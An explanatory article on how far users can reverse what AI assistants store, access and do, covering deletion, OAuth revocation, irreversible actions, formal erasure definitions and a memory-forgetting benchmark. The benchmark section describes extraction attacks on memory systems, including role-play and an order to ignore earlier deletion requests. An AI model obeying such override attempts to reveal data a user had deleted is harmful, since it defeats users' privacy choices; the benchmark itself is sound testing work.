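# Reversibility of AI assistants' memory and actions: deletion, withdrawal of permission and the logging of inferred intent

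## What an assistant stores, what it may access and what its actions leave behind

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers requests in ordinary language. Early versions kept nothing between conversations, but current ones store facts about a user and, if she connects her accounts, can read her mail, search her calendar and send messages in her name. Apple, Google, OpenAI and Meta are all introducing such features, according to Kumari's *AI memory explained*, a July 2026 overview in the Indian newspaper Business Standard.

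Reversibility is the extent to which a user can take back what an assistant stores, what it may access and what it has done. Deleting a memory affects what the provider stores, withdrawing a permission affects what the assistant may access from then on, and undoing an action affects the state of a calendar, bank account or inbox. Doing one of these does not accomplish the others. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, deleting a conversation does not disconnect an app, and disconnecting the app does not automatically delete the conversation or any memory.

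Researchers have studied some of these operations much more than others. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed work on agents (programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions) that keep information between sessions. Of the 435 works they coded, 269 deal with retrieving stored information, 66 with forgetting it and 27 with any form of rollback. They describe the collection as a scoped map, not a full census, so the counts are a rough guide to where research effort has gone. They are little evidence of how products behave.

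### The example

Ruth, a hypothetical user, is starting a course of medical treatment on Tuesday afternoons. She tells her assistant this in a chat and connects her calendar and mail. At her request, the assistant moves a team meeting from Tuesday to Thursday and writes to a colleague to explain that she will be away for treatment. A week later, Ruth decides she has shared too much, so she deletes the chat and disconnects her mail.

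Ruth is invented, but OpenAI documents ChatGPT's behaviour closely enough to trace most of what would happen to her information there.

### Where the information is afterwards

The chat disappears from Ruth's history at once, and she cannot get it back, even through customer support. OpenAI keeps its copy for longer and schedules it for permanent deletion, together with any mail or calendar data inside it, according to its *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*. It makes exceptions for text that it has already de-identified and separated from her account, and for text that it must keep for security or legal reasons.

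A saved memory is a fact or preference that an assistant stores apart from the chat and reuses in later chats. If ChatGPT saved "Ruth has treatment on Tuesdays", that entry remains after the user deletes the chat. OpenAI's original announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, already told users that deleting a chat does not erase its memories. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* now tells users to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information, and then to check the other places where it appears. Deleting the chat matters because a user who turns memory off and later turns it on again may find that ChatGPT has created new memories from the chats still in her history.

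Derived memories are harder to find. These are records such as summaries, extracted facts and profile entries that the system produced from what Ruth said. One might read "prefers no meetings on Tuesday afternoons". It contains no medical word, and Ruth might not recognise it as a trace of the treatment. ChatGPT shows users a memory summary, but OpenAI states that it does not include everything the assistant can draw on. Joshi (2025), in *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, describes the same gap in an earlier version of the product. She asked ChatGPT what it knew about her personal life, and the answer did not fully match the list of saved memories in her settings. She guessed that the assistant had searched her old chats when she asked.

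Many systems also turn stored text into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and keep them in an index so that the assistant can search by similarity. Ding and colleagues argue that a deletion must also remove these embeddings, along with summaries and cached prompts (temporary copies of text recently given to the model, which save the system from processing it again). Sriram Subramanya, a software executive whom Kumari interviewed, said that users can rarely verify whether a deletion has reached every layer.

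Whether ChatGPT indexes a connected account depends on who set up the connection. OpenAI says an ordinary connection does not automatically create a personal index of the user's mail or files. However, an employer's administrator can have ChatGPT index selected company sources in advance, and OpenAI warns that this arrangement can continue for other authorised users after one person disconnects.

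Providers also keep copies for their own purposes. Backups let a provider restore its systems after a failure, and a backup made before Ruth deleted her chat still contains it until the provider replaces or destroys that backup. Safety logs record activity so that staff can investigate abuse and faults. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

The chat may also have become training data, the text from which a provider builds or improves its models. On personal accounts this depends on the setting "Improve the model for everyone", which, when on, allows OpenAI to use both chats and remembered information. Data that ChatGPT fetches from Gmail or Google Calendar gets more protection under OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ*, but it loses that protection if Ruth pastes it into the chat herself, submits the conversation as feedback,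 or receives it in ChatGPT's response. The last exception is broad, because even listing her Tuesday appointments puts calendar data into a response.

The provider holds all the records described so far, but others are elsewhere. Ruth's calendar shows the meeting on Thursday, and her mail account has a copy of the message in its sent folder. The companies behind connected apps may have received more than the request, since ChatGPT can pass them relevant parts of the conversation and, where settings permit, existing memories. OpenAI notes that each company handles what it receives under its own terms. The colleague has the message in his inbox, where none of the controls in Ruth's assistant can affect it.

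### Five senses of "deleted"

When a provider tells Ruth that her information is gone, the claim can mean at least five different things.

| Sense | What has happened | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden from view | The user no longer sees the item, or the assistant avoids mentioning it | The item itself, still available to the system |
| Logically deleted | The system has marked the item as deleted and no longer shows or retrieves it | The bytes on the disk, and copies elsewhere |
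| Physically overwritten | Other data has replaced the bytes | Copies that the overwriting missed, such as backups |
| Cryptographically erased | The provider has destroyed the key that decrypts the data | Unreadable bytes, and any copy that did not depend on that key |
| Without further influence | The system behaves as it would if it had never held the information | Possibly bytes that the system never consults |

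ChatGPT's option "Don't mention this again" hides a piece of information by reducing future references to it, but leaves the source in place. Some research systems do something similar by lowering the rank of old memories over time, though Ding and colleagues point out that the right query will still retrieve them. Deleting a chat in ChatGPT hides it at first and is later supposed to delete it permanently, but OpenAI's instructions for deleting chats do not specify whether "permanent" means overwriting the data or destroying an encryption key.

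Cryptographic erasure is attractive for backups because the provider can destroy one encryption key instead of finding and deleting every old copy. It works only if the provider planned for it by encrypting each user's data with a separate key. If a million users share a key, the provider won't destroy it to delete one user's data, because that would make everyone else's data unreadable too.

The kinds of deletion in the table protect against different risks, so the last one is not necessarily the strongest. A provider can overwrite every byte of Ruth's chat while the preference derived from it, about Tuesday afternoons, still shapes how the assistant arranges her week. A logically deleted record may have no effect on any later answer but still be readable to an engineer, an intruder or a court. Ruth probably wants the bytes removed so that nobody can read the data, and its influence removed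 so that the assistant can't act on it.

### How an access token works

Ruth can withdraw the assistant's access to her mail without disturbing anything else because she did not give it her password. An application that has a user's password can do whatever the user can do, and the user can shut it out only by changing the password, which also shuts out every other application that uses it. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (IETF, 2021), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, lists these among the problems that the OAuth protocol was meant to solve. The draft revises the version set out in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012).

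The assistant sends Ruth to her mail provider's sign-in page, where she proves who she is and approves a list of permissions. The provider then issues the assistant an access token, a credential that carries specific permissions and a specific lifetime. The assistant presents the token with each request, and the mail service responds within the token's limits. The IETF draft gives the everyday example of a printing shop that fetches a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site without learning her password.

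Each permission on the list is called a scope. Notebookcheck, a technology site, compares scopes to the doors an app may open inside an account. OpenAI lists the scope "gmail.modify" for Gmail and "calendar.events" for Google Calendar. The Gmail scope, as its name suggests, covers changing mail as well as reading it.

The common type is a bearer token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) specifies that any party holding one can use it without proving possession of a cryptographic key. A token works much like a hotel key card, which opens the door for whoever holds it until the card expires or the front desk cancels it.

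Cancelling an assistant's access is called revocation. Ruth can disconnect her mail account in the assistant's settings or remove the assistant through her mail provider. Google tells its users that an app whose access they remove can no longer reach their Google Account. Testing is needed to establish whether revocation always takes effect promptly and completely. Even when it works perfectly, it stops only future requests. It does not undo the results of earlier ones, and an April 2025 version of Google's help page warned users that a disconnected app might keep data they had already shared with it. Revocation also does not affect other connections. Ruth disconnected her mail but not her calendar, so the assistant can still move her meetings. Since 28 August 2026 ChatGPT has also accepted several Gmail accounts at once, and disconnecting one leaves the others active.

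### Actions that a user can undo, offset or neither

The moved meeting and the message raise a separate problem, because they changed things outside the assistant. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies such actions with a scheme that goes back to database research of the 1980s. An action *a* is reversible if it has an inverse *a*⁻¹ such that

exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id

or, in words, carrying out the action and then its inverse leaves the world as though neither had happened. An action is compensable if it has no exact inverse but some further action, such as a refund, brings things to an acceptable state. It is irreversible if nothing can offset it, or only at prohibitive cost. Clearing a draft text field is reversible and completing a financial settlement is not, to take two examples from *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate ordinary software through its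 windows and buttons.

Moving Ruth's meeting back to Tuesday may not fully reverse the original change. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. First, someone must have a full record of the earlier state, which the calendar probably supplies. Second, the person undoing the action must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, which Ruth can do if she owns the meeting. Third, outsiders must not have seen, received or acted on the changed state. If a participant has already filled the free hour on Tuesday, moving the entry back restores the calendar but leaves the participant double-booked. The action is then compensable at best, through an apology and another round of scheduling.

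Undoing an action can also cause damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit text files, then let a second writer make a later change. Restoring the saved original erased the second writer's work every time. A more careful procedure compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit. It preserved the later work when the two changes were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it stopped and left the file unchanged.

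The message to the colleague is a clear case of an irreversible action. Waghmare and Sufi count the intended delivery of content to an outsider as irreversible even if the sender can delete the stored message, since deletion does not make the reader forget. A follow-up could correct a wrong date but could not make the treatment private again. If the assistant had saved the message as a draft and waited, Ruth could have discarded it.

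In Waghmare and Sufi's catalogue of 536 tools available to agents, 203 change something outside the agent, and the draft labels mark 115 of those as irreversible. These figures are uncertain. When one of the two authors reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were more severe. Part of the disagreement was over whether to count incidental observation by other people, which is also the difficulty with the meeting.

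### The two legal rights

In the European Union, two provisions of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) support Ruth's position. Article 7(3), which the Dresden data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces, gives her the right to withdraw consent and requires that withdrawing be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful, so if the assistant read her mail with valid consent last week, that reading stays lawful after she disconnects. The article applies only where consent was the legal basis for the processing, so pressing "disconnect" is not always a withdrawal of consent in the legal sense.

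Article 17, the right to erasure, entitles a person to have an organisation erase her personal data "without undue delay" on any of several grounds. Spain's tax office, the Agencia Tributaria, reprints these grounds in *Right of deletion*. One is that she has withdrawn her consent and the organisation has no other legal basis for processing the data. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, lists exceptions to the right that include compliance with a legal obligation and the defence of legal claims, so a provider may lawfully keep some of Ruth's data after she makes a valid request.

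## Formal definitions: what complete deletion of a memory requires

Article 17 requires a provider to erase Ruth's data but does not describe the state its systems must be in afterwards. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, used methods from cryptography to write the first general definition of deletion. They wrote it for an honest provider that wants to delete the data and needs to know whether its software does so. They did not try to give users proof of deletion, which is impossible in general because a dishonest provider can always keep a secret copy.

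### Deletion as if the data had never arrived

The definition compares two runs of the same system. In the real run, Ruth tells the provider about her treatment and later has the information deleted. In the ideal run, she never sends it. Deletion is complete if nobody who examines the provider's stored state, together with everything outsiders have received, can tell which run took place. In symbols, every test *D* must satisfy

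|Pr[*D*(real) = 1] − Pr[*D*(ideal) = 1]| ≤ ε(λ)

Here λ is a security parameter, comparable to the length of a key, and ε(λ) is an error that becomes negligible as λ grows. If ε is zero, the two runs are indistinguishable and the deletion is perfect.

This standard requires the provider to remove what it derived from the data as well as the data itself, which Garg and colleagues regard as more than the GDPR requires. The provider must also remove traces of the data from its storage layout. If it kept files side by side, a gap could reveal the size of a deleted file and perhaps its owner. One remedy is to use history-independent data structures, whose layout does not reveal the order of past operations.

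The provider also must not pass the data to anyone else, because it could not then restore the outside world to its state in the ideal run. Ruth's assistant wrote to her colleague about the treatment, so it fails the definition even if the provider later wipes every disk. Garg and colleagues offer a weaker version for providers that share data with parties who also honour deletion requests, as when a small storage company rents space from a larger one. That version could cover data shared with a connected app, but not what Ruth's colleague remembers.

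The definitions excuse the provider from dependencies that only the user knows about. Suppose a service uses a secret function to compute a pseudonym from a user's name, and she then submits the pseudonym as her name on a second account. If she deletes only the first account, the service still holds a disguised form of her name, but it had no reason to connect the two accounts. The provider remains responsible for dependencies it created itself, so it must track how it uses each person's data in order to find and remove that data later.

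Later researchers questioned whether deletion should require this much secrecy. A site that publishes its users' posts could never meet the 2020 standard, since readers have seen the posts. Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, therefore define deletion without a privacy requirement and show that history-independent data structures satisfy their definition. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) distinguishes deletion as confidentiality from deletion as control. The control definition lets users talk freely to everyone else and applies as soon as they delete something, so it covers users whose friends already know the deleted information.

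### Which messages a deletion must cover

The record-keeping is easier for an assistant than for most services, because ordinary software assembles the text that the model reads and can note what went into it. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, builds a definition on this fact. The context of a reply is the set of messages that the model had before it when it wrote that reply. A message taints a reply if it was in the reply's context, or in the context of an earlier reply that was itself in that context, and so on through a chain of any length. The dependency set of a message *m* consists of *m* and everything it taints:

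Dep(*m*) = {*m*} ∪ Dep(*m*′) for every reply *m*′ whose context contained *m*

Deleting *m* means removing all of Dep(*m*) from the history and leaving everything else.

In Ohrimenko's example, a user opens an eight-message conversation by telling the assistant that he lives in Paris. The user wrote the odd-numbered messages and the model wrote the even-numbered ones.

| Reply | Messages in its context | Tainted by message 1? |
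|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 and 3 | Yes |
| 6 | 5 | No |
| 8 | 1 and 7 | Yes |

To find what to delete, the software draws an arrow from each message to every reply whose context contained it, then follows the arrows from message 1. They lead to replies 2, 4 and 8. No arrows lead on from those replies, so the search ends with Dep(1) = {1, 2, 4, 8}, and the software keeps messages 3, 5, 6 and 7.

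A search for "Paris" would have found only messages 1 and 2. Replies 4 and 8 do not name the city, but a reader can infer it from them. Ohrimenko describes a similar chat with Google's Gemini, in which the user deleted every message that mentioned Paris but a reply about swimming in the Seine remained. When the user then asked for a paragraph for a job application, Gemini gave Paris as the preferred city.

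Chains matter because an assistant can pass information along after the original message has left its context. In a second version of the example, the context holds only the last five messages, so message 1 is gone by the time the model writes message 8. But message 1 was in the context when the model wrote message 4, and message 4 was in the context when it wrote message 8, which again reveals the location. Many assistants always include the latest exchange in the context. Under this definition, that links every reply to the one before it, so deleting one early message removes all the replies that follow.

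Ohrimenko's own system, DeLLM, avoids this by choosing each context with deletion in mind. It consists of a language model with no memory of its own, a database of past messages, and a graph of the arrows described above. When the user asks a question, DeLLM retrieves up to five past messages close in meaning to it and gives them to the model. It then records arrows to the reply from the question and from each retrieved message. When the user asks it to forget something, DeLLM finds the matching messages, follows the arrows and deletes everything it reaches. It could also show the user everything it would delete and ask for confirmation first.

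The smaller context has a mixed effect on the answers. With gpt-4.1-nano, DeLLM scored 79% on questions about past conversations, against 84% for a system that gave the model the whole history. On a longer collection of facts about fictitious authors, DeLLM scored 89% against 68%, probably because the relevant facts were harder for the model to find in the full history.

DeLLM tracks what the model read before it wrote a reply but not what the user had in mind, so it doesn't link "I live in Paris" to the user's later remark about running beside the Seine. That remark is deleted only if the initial search happens to match it. The definition also accepts logical deletion, so an attacker who reads the disk may still find the message.

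### Protection against a later theft

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) defines a standard called lineage-complete forward-secure erasure. It covers everything the system derived from a forgotten item and must hold against a thief who breaks in afterwards. The standard relies on a lineage graph, which records which stored items were in the context when the system wrote each later item. The graph resembles DeLLM's but also includes summaries, extracted facts, profile entries and embeddings, as well as replies. A source is an input such as a user's message. A derived memory's parents are the items that were in the context when the system wrote it, and a source's descendants are everything derived from it, directly or through other memories.

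This definition assumes a strong attacker who can read the encrypted files, the lineage graph, the logs, the backups and any deleted data still on the disk from the beginning. He lacks only the secret keys until some point after the forget request, when he obtains them in the form they have by then. Ameur and colleagues have in mind a stolen laptop, a seized server, a compelled disclosure or an operator who turns dishonest after the request.

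They test security with a guessing game. The attacker chooses two texts of equal length, and the system secretly stores one of them, either as a source or as a memory derived from other items. The attacker can create as many other items as he likes and can order deletions. Before he takes the keys, he must have ordered the deletion of the secret text or of one of its ancestors. He then guesses which text the system stored. His advantage is

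|2 × Pr[correct guess] − 1|

which is 0 if he can do no better than toss a coin and 1 if he is always right. The system is secure if the advantage is negligible for every efficient attacker.

Some common deletion methods fail this test. Suppose a provider encrypts each item under a separate key and destroys only the key to Ruth's message. The key to the summary that the assistant wrote from her message still exists, so the attacker opens the summary and wins.

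The graph is not encrypted, so the attacker may see that something existed and how many items descended from it. This makes the game less strict than the 2020 definition in one respect. Garg and colleagues had suggested a similar relaxation, in which a provider may remember that it deleted something but not what it was.

### Why the recorded descendants are enough

Protecting the recorded descendants is useful only if the record is complete. Ameur and colleagues prove that it is complete if the system follows what they call the sound rule, which is to list as a memory's parents every input the model had when it wrote that memory, whether or not the model appeared to use it.

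The proof treats the model as a function of its context, its fixed weights and some random numbers, and assumes that the sources are independent of one another. It goes through the stored items in the order they appeared and shows that only Ruth's message *s* and its descendants can contain information about *s*. Other sources are independent of *s* by assumption. If the graph does not list a derived memory as a descendant of *s*, none of that memory's parents can be *s* or a descendant of *s*. The parents appeared earlier, so the proof has already shown that they contain no information about *s*. The model therefore produced the memory from a context with no information about *s*, and the memory cannot contain any either. The proof requires a record of what entered the prompt, but no knowledge of how the model works.

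The paper acknowledges three limits to this guarantee. The model's weights may already contain the information. Another source may repeat it, so if Ruth mentioned her treatment in two chats, deleting one leaves the other and its descendants intact. Copies may also have left the system before the deletion request, as her message to the colleague did.

In practice, the software that records parents must also have access to the entire prompt. If a tool reads stored memories by some other route, the graph will lack the corresponding arrows and the proof will no longer apply.

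### Keys that follow the lineage graph

Linera, the system that Ameur and colleagues built to meet their definition, makes the key to each memory depend on the keys to its parents. Suppose the assistant uses Ruth's message *s* to write a daily summary *r*, and later uses *r* to write a profile entry *w*. Leaving out any other parents, the keys are

*k*(*s*) = *F*(*S*, *s*)

*k*(*r*) = HKDF(*k*(*s*), *F*(*S*, *r*))

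*k*(*w*) = HKDF(*k*(*r*), *F*(*S*, *w*))

*S* is a master secret, and *F* combines it with an item's random label to give a number that looks random to anyone without *S*. HKDF is a standard function that mixes several secrets into a new key. To read the profile entry, the system needs the key to the summary, and for that it needs the key to Ruth's message. If the system can no longer compute *F*(*S*, *s*), the message, summary and profile entry all become unreadable.

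The difficulty is to remove the ability to compute *F*(*S*, *s*) while keeping the same function for every other item. Linera uses a puncturable pseudorandom function, which can be pictured as a binary tree. The root holds a secret number, and a hash function turns each node's number into the numbers for its two children. Each item's label gives the path to a leaf, and the number at that leaf is *F*(*S*, item).

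For example, a tree might have four leaves, 00, 01, 10 and 11. At first the system stores only the root, from which it can compute all four. To delete leaf 01, it stores the number at leaf 00 and the number at branch 1, which still produces 10 and 11. It then destroys the root. The remaining numbers can't be used to compute 01, because nobody can run the hash function backwards. Linera's tree has 32 levels, so each deletion adds at most 32 numbers to the stored secret.

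One cryptographic erasure thus covers the message, the summary and the profile entry, and the provider does not need to find the summary or the profile entry. The extra term *F*(*S*, *r*) in the summary's key also lets the provider delete a mistaken summary, and anything built on it, while keeping the original messages. Linera stores embeddings in encrypted groups, each with a key that depends on the keys of all its members. To delete one member, the system decrypts the group, removes that member and builds a new group from the remaining members. Old copies of the group become unreadable along with the deleted member.

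The security proof follows the keys from parent to child. After the deletion, *F*(*S*, *s*) looks like a random 256-bit number that the attacker has never seen. The key to any child of *s* mixes in that number, so it looks random too, as do the keys to all the child's descendants. Without these keys, an attacker learns nothing useful from the encrypted texts. Ameur and colleagues calculate that even 2⁶⁴ guesses at each of the two hash functions would add less than 2⁻¹⁵⁵ to the attacker's advantage. This calculation assumes the functions are perfectly random. A second proof drops that assumption but gives a weaker bound.

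The provider must still destroy every earlier version of *S*. If last night's backup includes the master secret, a thief can use it to recompute the deleted key. But a provider that keeps only one copy of *S* could lose all of a user's memories in a hardware failure. Ameur and colleagues suggest keeping the secret in dedicated security hardware, apart from the ordinary backups.

### How much else disappears

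The sound rule deletes every memory that the model wrote while the forgotten message was in its context, including memories that contain nothing from that message. How much is lost depends on fan-in, the number of source turns (individual conversation messages) behind a memory, including those that reached it indirectly through older summaries.

Suppose a user deletes a random share *p* of all turns. Each turn survives with probability 1 − *p*. A memory with fan-in *f* survives only if all *f* of its turns do, and if the deletions are independent the probabilities multiply:

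Pr[memory survives] = (1 − *p*)^*f*

If the user deletes 1% of turns, a memory with a fan-in of 4 survives with probability 0.99⁴, or about 0.961, so the expected loss is 3.9%. With a fan-in of 100, the probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.366, and the expected loss is 63.4%. The expected loss reaches 50% at a fan-in of about 69.

Ameur and colleagues checked the formula on LoCoMo, a set of ten very long two-person conversations. A session writer read a whole session and three memories retrieved from earlier sessions, then wrote a summary and up to eight facts. A window writer extracted up to three facts from a few consecutive turns, without access to earlier memories. The first five rows below come from two conversations and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, while the last two come from all ten conversations and a 7-billion-parameter model.

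| Text given to the writer | Average fan-in | Predicted loss at 1% | Measured loss at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 turns | 2.0 | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| 4 turns | 3.8 | 3.7% | 3.9% |
| 8 turns | 7.0 | 6.8% | 7.0% |
| 16 turns | 11.7 | 11.0% | 12.0% |
| Whole session and earlier memories | 126.2 | 67.3% | 64.4% |
| 4 turns, larger model | 3.8 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Whole session and earlier memories, larger model | 181.5 | 77.2% | 73.0% |

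For four-turn windows, the measured loss of 3.8% almost exactly matches the simple calculation. The session summaries lost 73.0%, more than the 63.4% calculated for a fan-in of 100, because their average fan-in was much higher, at 181.5. Putting that average into the formula gives 83.9%, which is too high because some memories have far fewer turns behind them than others and survive much more often. Applying the formula to each fan-in separately and then averaging gives 77.2%. The remaining gap of about four points may be chance, because the measurement averaged only three random selections of turns, and memories with shared sources disappear together, which makes the results vary more.

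Real users do not delete turns at random. Ruth would probably delete several messages about the same subject, and if they came from one session, many memories would depend on all of them. She would then lose fewer memories than the formula gives for that number of turns. The loss could still be large, since in an earlier run with the small model and five conversations, deleting a single turn removed 58 of 967 derived memories on average.

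Even more memories can be lost in existing software. mem0, an open-source memory system, gives its model the last ten messages whenever it extracts facts. When Ameur and colleagues applied the sound rule to mem0 and deleted two of six messages, only one of its 11 memories remained.

### Smaller contexts and rewriting

The table suggests the first remedy, giving the writer less text. This also improved the answers, which Ameur and colleagues scored by F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, using only questions whose evidence had survived. Before any deletion, the larger model scored 31.8 with memories from four-turn windows and 27.8 with memories from whole sessions. After 1% of turns were deleted, it scored 30.7 with memories from windows and 13.8 with memories from sessions.

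Small windows may suit some memories better than others. A writer that sees four turns can record that Ruth has treatment on Tuesdays, but it can't detect while writing that she gave a different day last month. The assistant would have to reconcile the two when it answers a question. The benchmark scores suggest it often can, though they come from open models with at most 7 billion parameters.

The second remedy is to rewrite the lost memories from the sources and memories that survive. The new versions have only surviving parents, so by the earlier proof they contain nothing that came from the forgotten message. Ohrimenko proposes the same treatment for summaries in DeLLM. In the LoCoMo test, rewriting brought the session version from 13.8 back to 27.9. The rewriting took 19 minutes and covered 169 of the 272 sessions, while the window version needed only 57 short rewrites.

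Rewriting a summary requires the provider to keep the original messages. A service that discards conversations after extracting facts from them holds less personal data, but when one message must be deleted, it cannot rebuild the summary from the others.

### Rules that count only influential context

A provider could delete less by ignoring messages that were in the context but had little effect. Ohrimenko mentions several such rules, including following the arrows for only one or two steps, or estimating which parts of a context influenced a reply and disregarding the others. Ameur and colleagues tested a simple version, the attributed rule, which lists as parents only the three items in the context whose embeddings are closest to the new memory.

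In the five-conversation run, deleting 1% of turns removed only 19.4% of derived memories under the attributed rule, compared with 74.8% under the sound rule. But similarity does not reliably show where a detail came from. A summary of a busy day may resemble three other messages more closely than the one about Ruth's treatment and still mention the treatment. Linera would then compute the summary's key without using the key to Ruth's message, and the summary would stay readable after she deleted the message. This happened in the tests, where some summaries still revealed the topic of a forgotten message. Ameur and colleagues conclude that a provider using the attributed rule should not claim to erase derived data. A better estimate of influence would miss fewer cases but still could not guarantee erasure.

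Cutting off the chain after a fixed number of steps has a similar weakness, since a model can copy a door code from one summary to the next indefinitely. The sound rule avoids these errors but deletes many harmless memories. Which mistake is worse depends on what the user asked for. A user might accept losing most of her profile to delete a diagnosis, but she is unlikely to accept it to remove an outdated restaurant preference. Ohrimenko allows this choice, because a system that has recorded the full dependency set can show it to the user and let her decide.

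Garg and colleagues describe one case in which ignoring a weak influence is provably safe. A differentially private algorithm adds enough randomness that no single person's data changes the distribution of its results by much. The provider can keep such a result after deletions, as long as they do not cover too much of the data. This works for statistics about many people but not for a personal memory, which is useful because it depends on what one person said.

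### What someone can still infer

Even a perfect lineage graph covers only information that passed through the system. Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases*, consider what an observer can infer about deleted data from unrelated records that remain. In their example, a company deletes one employee's salary band. Her team, job title and level are still in the table, and colleagues who match her on all three are all in band B4. Nobody derived those entries from her salary, so the sound rule would not delete them, but together they reveal that she was in B4 too.

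The proof of the sound rule assumes that sources are independent, so it doesn't cover this problem. Ruth's sources are unlikely to be independent. If she deletes her message about the treatment, her calendar may still show a hospital's address every Tuesday.

Chakraborty and colleagues propose limiting how much the system adds to an observer's knowledge. Let π be the observer's beliefs about the deleted value, expressed as probabilities, before seeing what remains, and π′ the observer's beliefs afterward. A deletion guarantee would bound the change from π to π′. It would not require the observer to end up uncertain, because the observer may have known a good deal already. As a reference point, they suggest what someone could have inferred just before the value entered the database.

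Reaching that point may require deleting other records, and the choice of records can itself reveal information. Suppose that team and job title predict salary only in the higher bands. If the company deletes those two entries to protect a salary, an observer who notices the gap learns that the salary was probably high. Chakraborty and colleagues found that most existing systems control only the remaining data, not the pattern of deletions. Linera's readable graph has a related weakness, since it shows how many memories were derived from the forgotten message.

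Such a bound also depends on knowing which facts predict which others. The provider can list the connections it has found, but an observer may know of more. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore split the possible leakage into a part that the system controls and a remainder that the provider must estimate or declare as a risk. New records can invalidate the bound. If Ruth books a hospital taxi a month after deleting her message, the booking makes the deleted message easier to guess, and the provider would have to check its guarantee again.

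## Laboratory tests of forgetting in agent memory

If Ruth tells her assistant in a chat to forget her treatment, the software must recognise this as an instruction to delete, find the entries it covers and remove them without damaging the rest. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems on this task with BEMULA, a benchmark they released in October 2026. No system passed on more than 1.5% of the requests.

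### How BEMULA scores a forget request

A language model wrote 50 long dialogues between invented users and an assistant, the longest with 3,500 turns. The users mention facts about their homes, health, money and hobbies, and later ask the assistant to forget some of them. The dialogues contain 135 such requests, of six types.

| Type of request | Number | Example of what the user wants forgotten |
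|---|---|---|
| One fact | 32 | A physical examination in December 2024 |
| Several facts | 23 | A plan to study critical care nursing, and a favourite cycling trail |
| A whole category | 26 | Everything about the user's finances |
| An inference | 13 | How long she has lived in her home, which she never said but the assistant could work out |
| A period | 20 | Everything around June 2024 |
| A replacement | 21 | Her old taste in restaurants, now that she prefers Italian ones |

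Xie and colleagues made a control version of each dialogue, identical except that small talk replaces the forget requests and the assistant's replies to them. A system gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it can state the fact after the control version and reports it as unavailable after the version with the request. Without the control, a system that had never stored the fact would also get credit.

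Further questions test whether the system still knows unrelated facts and can learn a new fact of the same kind. Five attacks then try to extract the deleted fact: an indirect question, a role-play, an order to ignore earlier deletion requests, a yes-or-no guess, and an attempt to piece the answer together from related facts.

A request passes only if the system answers all of these questions correctly, more than a dozen on average. An attack counts as defeated only if the same attack succeeded in the control version, so a model that refuses trick questions in both versions fails the request. Even a system that deleted perfectly would probably score well below 100%.

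LangMem, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as its language model, had the best result, passing two of 135 requests (1.5%). Two other systems passed one request each with the same model, and no other combination of system and model passed any.

### Why the systems failed

The separate scores are more informative than the pass rate. In the table, the first figure in each pair comes from tests with GPT-5.6-Luna and the second from tests with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. "Forgot" is the share of direct questions the system answered correctly after the request. "Kept" is the share of unrelated facts it could state in both versions, and "resisted" is the share of attacks that worked in the control version and failed after the request.

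| System | Effect a forget request can have | Forgot (%) | Kept (%) | Resisted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Context | The model reads it along with the whole history | 26.8 / 53.6 | 73.3 / 46.0 | 27.6 / 32.9 |
| Naive RAG | None; the system stores it like any other message | 14.7 / 12.5 | 67.3 / 64.7 | 12.9 / 11.8 |
| LangMem | The model can remove related notes | 37.9 / 40.6 | 20.0 / 74.0 | 25.6 / 35.7 |
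| Mem0 | The model can change or delete related facts | 8.5 / 17.0 | 80.0 / 86.7 | 4.7 / 12.6 |
| A-MEM | The model can rewrite related notes | 33.0 / 29.5 | 59.3 / 54.0 | 24.7 / 21.2 |
| LightMem | None during the dialogue; updates run offline | 17.9 / 12.9 | 88.0 / 94.0 | 18.0 / 10.4 |
| SimpleMem | It affects only the note written at that moment | 16.1 / 17.9 | 82.7 / 84.7 | 18.7 / 20.0 |

Several of these systems have no way to delete anything. Naive RAG stores every message and retrieves those closest in meaning to a question. When a user asks it to forget her physical examination in December 2024, it stores that request too, which adds a second copy of the fact. SimpleMem condenses each stretch of conversation into notes once and never edits them. LightMem merges and updates its entries, but only in a separate offline stage. A product that ran this stage every night might do better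 than its scores indicate.

Mem0 gives its language model each new message together with similar stored facts, and the model can add, change or remove entries, but it seldom removed any. With GPT-5.6-Luna, Mem0 forgot no facts in response to the simplest type of request, and its failed answers usually repeated word for word the information it was supposed to delete. A-MEM cannot delete a note but can overwrite one, which explains its higher scores.

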